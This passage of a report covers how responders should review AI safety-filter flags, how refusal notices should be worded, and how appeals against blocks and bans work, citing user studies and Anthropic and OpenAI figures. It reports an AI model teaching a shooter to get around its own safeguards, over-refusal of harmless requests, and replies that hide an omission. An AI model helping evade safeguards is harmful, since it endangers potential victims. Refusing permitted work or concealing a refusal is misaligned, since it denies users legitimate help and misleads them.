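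Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if it came with relevant evidence. The support they quote is thin. One analyst reckoned that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time. This leaves out the time that the other 40% would waste and the attacks that wrong information might hide. Less accurate output is acceptable only if analysts check the evidence, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that many people don't.

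The same paper reports that a display adapted to the analyst's role cut average triage time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. It doesn't state how many analysts took part or how the researchers assigned them, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a result.

Interviewees in Alahmadi and colleagues' study complained about tools that described an alarm in one sentence and kept the logic behind it secret. An operator who is told only "could enable cyber harm" has much the same complaint. The interviewees wanted alarms to be reliable, explainable and adapted to the organisation, and to give analysts enough context and support for their own reasoning. They had more respect for rules they had written themselves.

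### What analysts did in tests

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own operations centre. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools to decide whether each alarm was true or false and to write down why.

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%. They explained 57 of those 60, but only 22 of the explanations (39%) identified the actual cause. The 83% is less impressive because four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%.

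Analysts did best when a single fact explained the alarm. All 12 recognised a routine scan by the company's own security scanner, and eight explained it correctly, because the asset database identified the machine. In another case, a special firewall rule for developers had set off the alarms. Eleven analysts correctly called these false, but only one gave the correct reason. Several said that information was missing, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts struggled to find the information under time pressure, but say that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly.

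A safety filter's block stops one request, but it doesn't show whether an intruder is using the account. Reviewers may still be tempted to reason like one analyst, who finished in 18 minutes and wrote of one alarm, "action was prevented, it is OK".

A poor explanation matters when someone else has to use it. If a responder closes the login flag because it "looks normal", the next responder can't tell whether that judgement also applies to tomorrow's flag from the same account. They could check and reuse a specific reason, such as "the repository lists the engineer as a contributor".

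In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues tested whether a better layout would help. They first watched five junior analysts carry out 400 investigations. The analysts looked at the context of the affected machine in 97% of them, but checked what the rule was meant to detect in only 53% and looked for related alerts in 48%. Some switched repeatedly between logs and outside websites during a single investigation.

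The researchers then built a tool that lays out four kinds of information in order: whether the alert is relevant, related alerts, context, and evidence of an attack. It fetches some of the information automatically and provides ready-made searches for more. Four other analysts used it on 18 of the earlier alerts. On real attacks, they took a median of 5.5 steps, compared with 8 without the tool, and looked at related alerts every time instead of half the time. On harmless alerts, the tool did not reduce the number of steps, and some analysts kept looking after they had enough information to close the case.

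Kersten and colleagues didn't report whether decisions became more accurate, and steps don't all take the same amount of time. They cite an earlier evaluation in which following this order raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. Someone who was right half the time would then be right 73% of the time. The lack of any saving on harmless alerts is a serious limitation for a filter whose flags are 98% false, because responders spend nearly all their time on those alerts.

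Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBuddy*, tested an assistant that selects which facts to show. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four network alerts under each of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Correct | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All the information | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only the information the assistant selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
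| The assistant's selection, with the option to add more | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

People working with the assistant did better than the assistant alone, which got 75% right. But the same condition always came last, so fatigue may explain some of the drop, and experienced analysts might make better use of the extra information. Every condition included explanations, so the gain came from selecting facts better, not from adding explanations.

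The tests by Kersten and Singh provide some evidence that organising and selecting facts helps analysts. They don't show whether explaining a detector's verdict makes an analyst's decision more accurate, although many of the interviewees expected it to.

### An order for the screen

This evidence suggests showing a few facts about each flag in a fixed order, with everything else available in one click. The order below is a proposal that a team should test on its own reviewers before relying on it.

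The screen should begin with a summary, readable in seconds, of the request, the filter's action, and whether the user received an answer. If the filter ran after the reply, the user may already have the harmful content, which makes the case more urgent.

Next, the responder needs to know **why the filter flagged the content**, including the rule and the passages that raised the score. Kersten and colleagues put this step first because nobody can judge whether a flag is relevant without knowing what triggers it. In the login case, a link should lead directly to the attack strings in the test file.

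**Account history and related flags** come third, because they can change the odds that a flag is a real incident more than anything else on the screen. Analysts often didn't search for related alerts on their own, so the system should do it for them.

The responder then needs **harmless causes to rule out**, each listed with a fact that would confirm it. Without such a fact, "May be authorised testing" fits almost any cybersecurity flag and would make it too easy to dismiss a real attack. Listing these causes after the account history lets the responder see any signs of trouble before the innocent explanations.

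**Possible actions** come fifth, probably later than the analysts in Rastogi and colleagues' study would like. A responder who sees "close as false positive" first has less reason to read the evidence. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees also considered specific recommendations riskier than general explanations, because a wrong action can make an incident worse. In an emergency, a temporary account pause could go at the top, since the responder can undo it.

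**Model detail**, such as the score and the filter version, should appear only on request. It helps whoever repairs the filter, but it rarely determines what the responder should do about an account.

The table shows this screen for the engineer's request and for the same request from an intruder who has stolen the engineer's account. The details are invented.

| Part of the screen | The engineer | The intruder |
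|---|---|---|
| What happened | At 09:14 UTC, the user asked for weaknesses in login code and attached a test file. The filter blocked the request before any output. | The same |
| Why the filter flagged it | The rule covers ways around a login. The words "an attacker could use to get in" and the strings at line 2,140 of the test file raised the score. | The same |
| Account history and related flags | Usual device and country. Two earlier flags about the same website, both closed as legitimate work. | New device and country since 08:50. Eleven flags since then, about nine other companies' login pages. |
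| Harmless causes to rule out | Work on the user's own site: the repository lists the engineer as a contributor. | Work on the user's own site: true of this site, but not of the other nine. Travel: the employer knows of none. |
| Possible actions | Close as legitimate work and let the request through. | End the account's sessions and call the employer's security team. |
| Model detail, on request | Score 0.83, threshold 0.70, filter version 3.2 | The same |

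All the information the filter can provide about its decision is the same in both columns, so a responder who saw only the request, the highlight and the score would have to treat the engineer and the intruder alike. With the history and the repository, the responder may be able to close the engineer's flag in a minute. The form for closing it should include a field for the fact that decided the case, so that the next responder can check it.

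### Where the comparison with network security fails

None of these studies tested people who review a safety filter's flags, and their job differs from a network analyst's in ways that affect the design. A false network alarm mainly wastes the analyst's time, but when a filter blocks a request by mistake, the engineer who sent it has already been denied an answer. Ranking flags by likely harm puts many of these mistakes at the bottom of the queue, where nobody may ever look at them, so complaints from blocked users need a separate queue.

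The correct answer is also harder to establish. Moosmann and colleagues could compare decisions with the centre's incident records, and Kersten and colleagues knew which alerts were attacks because they had inserted the attacks themselves. Whether a request for login weaknesses is harmful can depend on the user's intent, which the responder may never learn. A team may therefore be unable to count its own mistakes reliably.

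Network analysts usually know something about the organisation they protect. They can learn its working hours and ask a colleague whether someone has installed a new scanner. A reviewer at the developer sees requests from strangers, though having the customer's own staff review them partly solves this problem. Analysts can also adjust many of their detection rules, but an operator with a hosted filter often has to ask the developer to change it.

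Reading a month of someone's conversations with an AI assistant is also a greater privacy risk than looking up what a server did last month, because the conversations could reveal details of the person's health, debts and marriage. The account history should therefore show dates, categories and outcomes first, and the responder should have to give a reason before reading the conversations themselves.

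### When someone may be in danger

For most flags, the responder decides whether a user broke a rule. For some, the more urgent question is whether someone is about to be harmed. The filter's score doesn't measure that risk, because it reflects how well the text matches a policy. A novelist's description of a massacre might score 0.99, while an understated message that names a school and a date might score 0.60.

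The responder now needs the surrounding conversation more than a highlight. Has the user named a target, a place or a time? Do they have the means to carry out a threat, and have they begun to prepare? Is there a plausible innocent reading, such as fiction? Closing the account may be the right response to the broken rule, but it doesn't protect possible victims, and it stops the company from seeing what the user does next.

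A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 has brought this decision before the courts. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the dead included students and family members. The province is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the shooting but failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

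Other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR). OpenAI denies this. Because the allegations are contested, they are not a sound basis for judging what the reviewers saw or how well they assessed it.

If the plaintiffs are right, the failure came after the review, and a better explanation of the flag would probably not have prevented it. The reviewers would have needed a procedure, agreed in advance, for deciding who could call the police and on what evidence. Staff responsible for the company's reputation should not have the final say. If the reviewers instead judged the danger too slight to report, the remedy might be better evidence or a different reporting standard.

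Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist found ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. A user who learns to do that may set off fewer flags while becoming more dangerous, so when a flag suggests a threat to life, the responder should also read the messages that the filter allowed.

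Reporting every violent conversation would give the police a new queue of cases to review. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 accounts for violence in a year, and five belong to people planning an attack. Reviewers who recognise four of the five and wrongly report 1% of the others would make about 104 reports, four of them correct. The other 100 might be about people writing fiction or venting anger.

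Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harms compare. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that a report would prevent if it is, and C the harm of a needless report. Reporting is worthwhile when q · H is greater than (1 − q) · C, which means when

q > C / (C + H)

If H is 999 times as large as C, the company should report any case with more than a 0.1% chance of being real. In the example, about 4% of the reports are right, well above that threshold. But C can also be large if armed police arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or if people stop telling an assistant about violent thoughts for fear of a report. Kitson describes the dispute as between the responsibility to report threats and the duty to protect users' confidentiality. The formula doesn't settle that dispute, but a company has to say how much weight it gives each side in order to use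 it.

When a responder escalates a case, they should give the person taking over the relevant messages and explain who the possible victims are, how much time there is to act, and which innocent explanations remain. If a responder decides not to call the police, they should write down why and set a time for someone to review the decision, because the user's next message may change it.

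## Telling a user that a request was refused

If the filter in the earlier example blocked everything it flagged, it would send out about 5,000 notices a day for harmless requests. Few of the recipients would ever hear from a responder, so the notice is all they have to go on. With a good one, they can:

- learn that a filter acted, and stop looking for a fault in their browser or their code;
- learn which area the block concerns;
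- rephrase the request;
- use another route, such as a different model or a programme for verified professionals;
- contest the block if they think it is wrong.

In Anthropic's chat applications, the notice of a fallback comes with a label showing which model wrote the answer. If the user has turned automatic switching off, Anthropic pauses the conversation and lets them edit the message or send it to a weaker model. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic extended these notices to its safeguards on AI development, which had been hidden.

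For the engineer with the login code, the most useful item on the list is another way to get the work done. Anthropic states that people can use Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to scan source code for vulnerabilities, but the automatic fallback goes to Opus 4.8. The engineer has to know to pick Opus 5.5 instead, and the notice could explain that in one more sentence.

### A partial answer pleased people more than a reason

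*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the style of a refusal matters. In the study, 480 people in the United States judged 3,840 chatbot replies. The researchers assigned each person eight questions to ask, four with a harmless motive and four with a harmful one. For example, a participant asking how organisations prevent network intrusions played either an IT specialist protecting a company or someone planning to break into one. The chatbot gave a full answer or refused in one of four styles, and participants rated each reply from 1 to 7.

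| Style | What the person receives | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything they asked for | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | General information, with no mention of a refusal | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | A refusal and an explanation of it | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | A refusal and an offer of related, safer information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
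| Bare refusal | A short refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

Refusals that gave a reason were rated 1.53 points higher for transparency than bare refusals, but only 0.77 points higher for satisfaction, perhaps because users still didn't get what they had asked for.

A partly compliant reply looks cooperative but leaves out the details a person could act on, and it does not disclose the omission. People with a harmless motive rated it 1.60 points higher for satisfaction than a refusal with a reason, and people with a harmful motive rated it 0.96 points higher. It also scored about as high for transparency, although it conceals the refusal, so that rating reflects only how open a reply seems. An engineer who made the login request and received general advice on login security, with no sign that anything was missing, might conclude that the code had passed the check.

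A filter can't write such a reply anyway. A labelled fallback comes closest, because the engineer gets whatever help a weaker model can give and knows that it came from a weaker model. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this combination of help and disclosure, but it seems more promising than any of the open refusals they tested.

The participants were playing roles and had no real website to release. Someone playing an IT specialist needs little more than general information about preventing intrusions, whereas a person with real code needs to know whether that code is safe. The researchers also couldn't confirm that people stayed in their roles. Each exchange ended after one reply, so the study measured how people felt about a refusal, not whether they went on to rephrase, complain or give up. Participants preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was harmful, so a developer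 who chose a notice by satisfaction alone would end up with no refusals.

### Explanations wear out

A security engineer will probably see more than one notice. Anthropic tells people who use Fable 5 for cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates, even though the model can help with routine tasks.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer*, studied what happens when refusals pile up. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 replies, a mixture of correct answers and made-up ones. Most groups also received refusals, either two or four of them, with or without a reason. The researchers based the higher number on a real case of over-refusal, in which the model Qwen2-VL had refused 23.4% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark. (Some models do worse. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 56.77% of answerable questions.)

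When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants found even the made-up answers more satisfying than the refusals, although they recognised those answers were less accurate.

These refusals concerned missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to a safety reason. Participants who received four explained refusals also read each of the two reasons twice, and the repetition may have been what annoyed them. Block notices are repetitive too, because their text is standard. For an engineer who sees the same notice ten times a day, better wording will probably help less than a setting that sends code reviews straight to a model that accepts them.

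### Who takes the blame

A refusal can be explained as a problem with the request or as a result of the developer's rules. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. In 70% of them, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules, and 1% claimed that the model was unable to help. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0 to 4% by early 2026.

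All 200 prompts in Li and colleagues' study were harmful, so it doesn't show how models word a refusal of an innocent request. Moral disapproval may suit someone who asks where to stab a person, but if models use the same tone for innocent requests, they will scold an engineer for doing ordinary work. Li and colleagues didn't measure how users react, but Nahar and colleagues cite a study by Pasch in which users rated refusals on ethical grounds substantially lower than standard replies.

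A filter's notice is also most accurate when the reason it gives is the developer's rules, because the filter has matched some text to a rule and hasn't established what the user meant to do. In about 2% of the cases Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter blocked the request and the only response was a technical error. They call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal".

### Evidence from removed posts

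Social media moderators have sent similar notices for years, and researchers can observe what people do after receiving them. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. About 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the survey invitation arrived. Of the 849 people who described the experience in their own words, 37% didn't understand why their post had been removed and 18% accepted the removal as appropriate.

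About 40% of the participants had received an explanation. They were more likely to consider the removal fair and slightly more willing to post again. Those who learned something new from the explanation thought the removal fairer, but whether they believed a person or a bot had written it made no significant difference. People who had spent longer on their posts thought the removal less fair, so an engineer who has just assembled a large upload may also be more likely to consider a refusal unfair.

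A survey like this can't show that the explanations caused the better opinions. Moderators who explain their decisions may also run friendlier communities, or they may explain mainly the clearest violations.

Reddit users who received explanations for post removals had lower odds of later removals, according to an analysis of 32 million posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019). Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a newer study by Shan and Qiu with similar results. Among about 10,000 Reddit users with 99,000 posts, removals were followed by fewer violations and more upvotes, and the association was stronger when users had received explanations or guidelines.

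An explanation may also affect people who see it addressed to someone else. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) covers 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two large Reddit communities. It matched users who had seen such an explanation with similar users who had not, and those who had seen one went on to post more. A filter's notice is private, so other users don't see it, but a public page of commonly blocked requests, with the reason for each, might have some of the same effect.

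*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, complicates the advice to explain more. It followed users after 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, and counted them as compliant if they neither posted much less afterwards nor kept breaking rules. Compliance was highest after notices from bots, and self-censorship was greatest after notices from shared moderation-team accounts. Since moderators never acted again against most users, the compliance score mostly reflects whether people kept posting. Bots may also have handled more of the trivial cases.

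Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations and direct personal address reduced resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. Only 33 of the 480 wording effects they tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A filter's developer still faces a similar problem, because the same notice goes to an engineer with a harmless request and to a real intruder. The wording should suit harmless users, because they are most of the people who are blocked.

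All of this evidence is observational, but *Common sense or censorship* describes an experiment with 2,870 people in several countries, including the United States and the Netherlands. The experiment compared removals with no explanation, with a link to the community guidelines and with a specific explanation. The resulting advice, as summarised by the Social Science Research Council, is to explain specifically why the content was removed and not to rely on a general explanation. The Council adds that people may see an algorithm as no worse a moderator than a human, though this can vary by culture. Together with the Reddit findings on bots, this suggests that a developer loses little by admitting that an automated filter acted.

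A professional interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) also complained that TikTok tells people only that they violated the Community Guidelines, not which rule they broke. The code "cyber" gives a refused user little more detail than that.

These findings transfer poorly to false positives in one respect. Many of the Reddit users had probably broken a rule, so fewer later removals could mean that they had learned it. The engineer broke no rule, so fewer blocks after the notice may mean that the engineer has stopped asking about security. The website would then be less safe, even though the developer's statistics on repeat blocks had improved.

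### A notice for a deliberate false positive

Fable 5's safety margin makes an honest refusal message harder to write, because the developer knows in advance that many of the blocked requests will be harmless. The table divides 10,000 invented cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Requests | Harmful ones among them | Blocked without a margin | Blocked with a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
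| Clearly safe | 9,000 | 0 | No | No |
| Probably harmless | 800 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Ambiguous | 150 | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Clearly dangerous | 50 | 45 | Yes | Yes |

The filter blocks 200 requests without the margin, 140 of them harmless, and 1,000 with it, 936 of them harmless. With the margin, it blocks four more harmful requests and 796 more harmless ones.

The filter blocks a margin of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones. Anthropic expected this to frustrate people but accepted it so that it could release the model's other abilities. The margin also protects against attempts to trick the filter, because someone who gets slightly past it reaches only requests that are probably harmless.

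Calling the engineer's request harmful would therefore overstate what the filter's decision shows. It would be more truthful to explain that the request fell in an area where the filter is cautious by design. The developer shouldn't certify the request as harmless either, since four of the 800 requests in the example were harmful.

Telling each user which group they were in would reveal roughly how high the request scored, and an attacker could use that information. Showing every refused user the same sentence avoids this: "This filter also stops many requests that are probably harmless." The sentence is true whatever the user asked, and it isn't an accusation. None of the studies above tested such a sentence, and people who see it often may read it as an excuse.

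### The biology revision of August 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter over several weeks. Staff took advice from experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the rules for what the filter should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. They then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the filter.

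In Anthropic's tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, explain biology to students and give clinicians more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because the same work can help develop a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

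The 85% figure covers fallbacks, including correct ones, so it isn't the reduction in false positives. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Still, the change helped most of the affected people more than a better notice could have, because they now get the answer.

The revision also changed the accurate explanation for a block. Suppose a nurse asked Fable 5 in July to interpret a blood test and was blocked with the code "bio". The accurate explanation was that the model didn't yet answer biology questions from anyone. A virologist who gets the same code in September has asked about an area that Anthropic restricts on purpose, and needs to hear about its verification programme for life science organisations. Developers should review the text of a notice whenever they change the filter behind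 it.

According to Anthropic, biology was among the areas with the lowest false-positive rates by September. The company charges for requests that the biology filter refuses before any output, but not for cybersecurity requests refused at that stage. Engineers are therefore still more likely than biologists to need a notice that the refusal may be a mistake.

### Four notices for the login block

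The wording of these notices is invented.

| Notice | Wording | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "We can't help with this request." | Guess |
| Reason code | "Blocked: cyber" | Identify the area, then guess |
| Reason with next step | "An automated safety filter stopped this request because it resembles a search for ways around a login. The filter also stops many requests that are probably harmless. It reads attached files, so one of them may have contributed. To check source code for weaknesses, try Opus 5.5. You can also report a mistake." | Reword the request, look at the test file, switch models or contest the block |
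| Accusation of intent | "You are trying to break into other people's accounts. We do not assist with crime." | Argue or leave |

The bare refusal is the weakest option. It came last on every measure that Zheng and colleagues used, and the engineer can't tell from it whether the filter or the model refused.

A reason code is better, but to a refused user it resembles the link to general guidelines in the moderation experiment. The code "cyber" confirms what an engineer who asked about attackers already suspected, and Jhaver and colleagues found that explanations were associated with a greater sense of fairness when they contained new information.

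The notice that gives a reason and a next step fits the evidence best. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a reason and a redirection each did better than a bare refusal when tested separately, but no study has tested the whole combination. The notice also has to be true, so its reason should come from the rule that the filter applied, not from a rationale that a model wrote afterwards. The next step has to work too. If Opus 5.5 also blocked the login code, the engineer would have wasted more time than with a bare refusal. The notice is fairly long at five sentences, so an application could show the first sentence and the next step immediately and the rest on request.

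Accusing a refused user would usually be wrong, because at the 1.9% precision in the earlier example, about 98 of every 100 people accused would have done nothing wrong. Even the intruder would learn no more from an accusation than from a neutral notice. A company with good evidence of an attack can act against the account, but that requires a separate decision and a way to appeal.

A developer could settle much of this by randomly assigning the notices, except the accusation, to its own users and later having reviewers identify the wrongly blocked requests. The main outcome should be whether the users who made those requests completed their legitimate task, on any model, within an hour or so. By the formula used for the reviewer test, about 384 wrongly blocked users per notice would be enough to detect a rise in the completion rate from 40% to 50%. The developer should also count how many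 harmful requests succeed on a second attempt after each notice, because an intruder can follow the same advice as the engineer.

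## Running an appeal against a block or a ban

The best of the four notices lets the engineer report a mistake, and how that report should be handled depends on what the engineer has lost. A block withholds one answer, which the engineer can often get another way within the hour, so an appeal against it needs a quick correction with little paperwork. A correction that arrives a week later no longer helps the engineer, though the developer can still use it to repair the filter. A ban takes away the whole account and often rests on a series of flags. The engineer can't simply try again and may have to prove something about work done weeks ago, so an appeal against a ban needs reasons, evidence and a reviewer with time to weigh them.

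### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

When Anthropic blocks a single cybersecurity request, it mostly offers the user an exemption instead of a review of the block. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, about new configuration options for scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes. The block message described the request as an apparent violation of the usage policy and linked to a form for the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the filters for approved security professionals.

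Anthropic aims to decide applications for the programme's lowest tier within two days, and people it turns down can reapply after seven days. Nobody reviews the original block as part of the application, and users on the free plan can't apply. In the case of the login code, the engineer would also be applying for permission to do something the policy already allows.

Members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can get a specific block reviewed. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a new member, asks the recipient to check first that the block happened in the approved organisation and that the activity isn't one Anthropic always prohibits. If both are true, the member can send the details through a false-positive form, and staff will review that block. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, Anthropic's guidance for an older model,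 also invited operators to report wrong blocks through support and said the reports help make the filters more accurate.

OpenAI asks members of Daybreak, its programme for verified security work, to contact support if a filter blocks a clearly defensive request. The details it asks for amount to a small decision record: the request number, the time, the model, the exact message, a short redacted description of the task, and whether the user owns the system or has permission to test it. A customer can also temporarily lose access to a model after repeated flags on the API. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer who needs access back before the seven-day period ends should contact support. If the operator hasn't given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access, so one engineer's login tests could stop everyone else's work.

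For action against accounts, the help pages of Anthropic and OpenAI describe these routes:

| Action | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Email the company with the details | Link in the warning email |
| Temporary restriction | "Request a review" button, for an organisation on hold | Link in the suspension email |
| Ban | Form that opens only after logging in with the banned account | Link in the closure email, or a separate form if the user can't find it |

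Neither company promises much of an explanation. Anthropic's page lists three general grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service. OpenAI's help page refers users to their notice for the reason, but its general policy, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), says only that the company "may" give reasons and "may" reassess. The policy does commit OpenAI to reversing the action if an appeal succeeds. OpenAI also asks people to explain why they believe the decision was a mistake, which is hard if they don't know what they are accused of.

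A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, describes a case similar to the login example. A user wrote that OpenAI closed their account in June 2026 for "Cyber Abuse" after their team used Codex, its coding agent, to scan their own app and servers. They said OpenAI then rejected their appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, another user reported a closure for the same reason after using ChatGPT to summarise job candidates' employment histories. Both posts give only the user's side, and OpenAI may have seen something the users left out. But the second user offered job postings and proof of domain ownership on the public forum, and a reviewer could have asked for both.

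### Anthropic's figures

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page includes government requests and child safety reports. Anthropic also publishes totals for bans and appeals. For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The table adds the two earlier half-years, from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2025), and the newest figures, published in July by Anthropic (2026).

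| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

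Anthropic's overturn rate, the share of appeals that reverse the original decision, stayed between 3% and 4% for a year and a half. It then tripled in the first half of 2026, when bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes.

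The mix of bans may also have changed. Since the second half of 2025, Anthropic's description of its bans has covered the terms of service and the rules on supported regions as well as the usage policy, but the totals don't show how many bans fall under each. Users may find it easier to disprove a mistaken finding about their location than a charge of misuse, so a larger share of location bans in 2026 could have raised the overturn rate. The figures in the same row may also cover different accounts, since staff may decide in July on an appeal that arrived in June.

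### Why few reversals don't mean few mistakes

It is tempting to read 0.12% as Anthropic's error rate for the second half of 2025. At best it is a minimum, because it counts only the mistakes that someone appealed and a reviewer recognised. If R is the number of reversals, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and d the share of those appeals that reviewers grant, then

wrong bans = R / (a · d)

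assuming that every reversal was correct. Two invented cases fit the published figures equally well:

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 2,125 | 68,000 |
| Share of all 1.45 million bans | 0.15% | 4.7% |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 80%, or 1,700 | 5%, or 3,400 |
| Appeals from them that reviewers grant | All 1,700 | Half, or 1,700 |

Anthropic's totals are consistent with both cases. The second doesn't require unusual behaviour, since a 5% appeal rate among wrongly banned users would still be above the average for all bans. Re-examining randomly chosen bans, whether or not anyone appealed, could distinguish the two cases.

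The overturn rate can rise or fall depending on who appeals. Someone with a hundred throwaway accounts may replace a blocked one instead of appealing, or may use a script to appeal every block, which lowers the rate. An innocent user may not appeal because they missed the email or assume that an appeal is hopeless.

The explanation in the notice also affects whether an appeal succeeds. An engineer who knows that the ban concerns login tests can send proof of owning the website. If the notice says only that the account "violated our policies", the engineer can do little more than deny wrongdoing, which gives the reviewer no new facts on which to reverse the ban. A company could therefore lower its overturn rate by giving vaguer explanations, even if its decisions were no more accurate.

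Reviewers also tend to follow a verdict they have already seen, and a reviewer in a hurry may simply repeat it. An incident at OpenAI suggests how this can hide errors. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that it had incorrectly suspended some accounts. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the status history, dates the incident to 5 June and shows that it was fixed in less than three hours. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user complained that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation despite the fault. A reply in another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, suggested that a user's appeal might have gone through before the fix. (That reply dates the mass suspension to 5 July, which may be a slip or a second incident.) If reviewers did reject such appeals, bans caused by a malfunction would have been counted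 in the statistics as correct decisions.

### Outside reviewers reverse far more

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can take some disputes with platforms to certified outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other social media services from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre reversed 59% of the 2,907 decisions it could review. Most of these concerned posts that a platform had left up after a complaint. The Centre reversed 52% of decisions to remove posts and 35% of account suspensions, though it reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions.

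Even 35% is about ten times Anthropic's overturn rate for the second half of 2025, but the difference doesn't measure how careless the platforms were. People brought only a tiny, self-selected share of the platforms' decisions to the Centre. The Centre could also judge a suspension only if the platform supplied the content behind it, and platforms rarely did.

In another 7,378 cases the platform sent nothing the Centre could review, and the Centre decided for the user by default. With those cases included, users won 88% of the time, mainly because evidence was missing. Some platforms told the Centre they couldn't find the post behind a suspension, even when the user had supplied the agreed details for identifying it. An AI developer that deletes conversations after 30 days could easily have the same problem. The Centre took 65 days on average to decide, so a developer needs to stop the deletion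 as soon as an appeal arrives.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five of these bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's success. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review.

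Users who won often saw no change, because the bodies' decisions aren't binding. The content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only around 13% of Meta cases. The most useful figure for a developer may be 35.8%, the share of completed cases in which the platform corrected itself after receiving the user's explanation and before User Rights had to rule. A developer could read that explanation itself on the first day.

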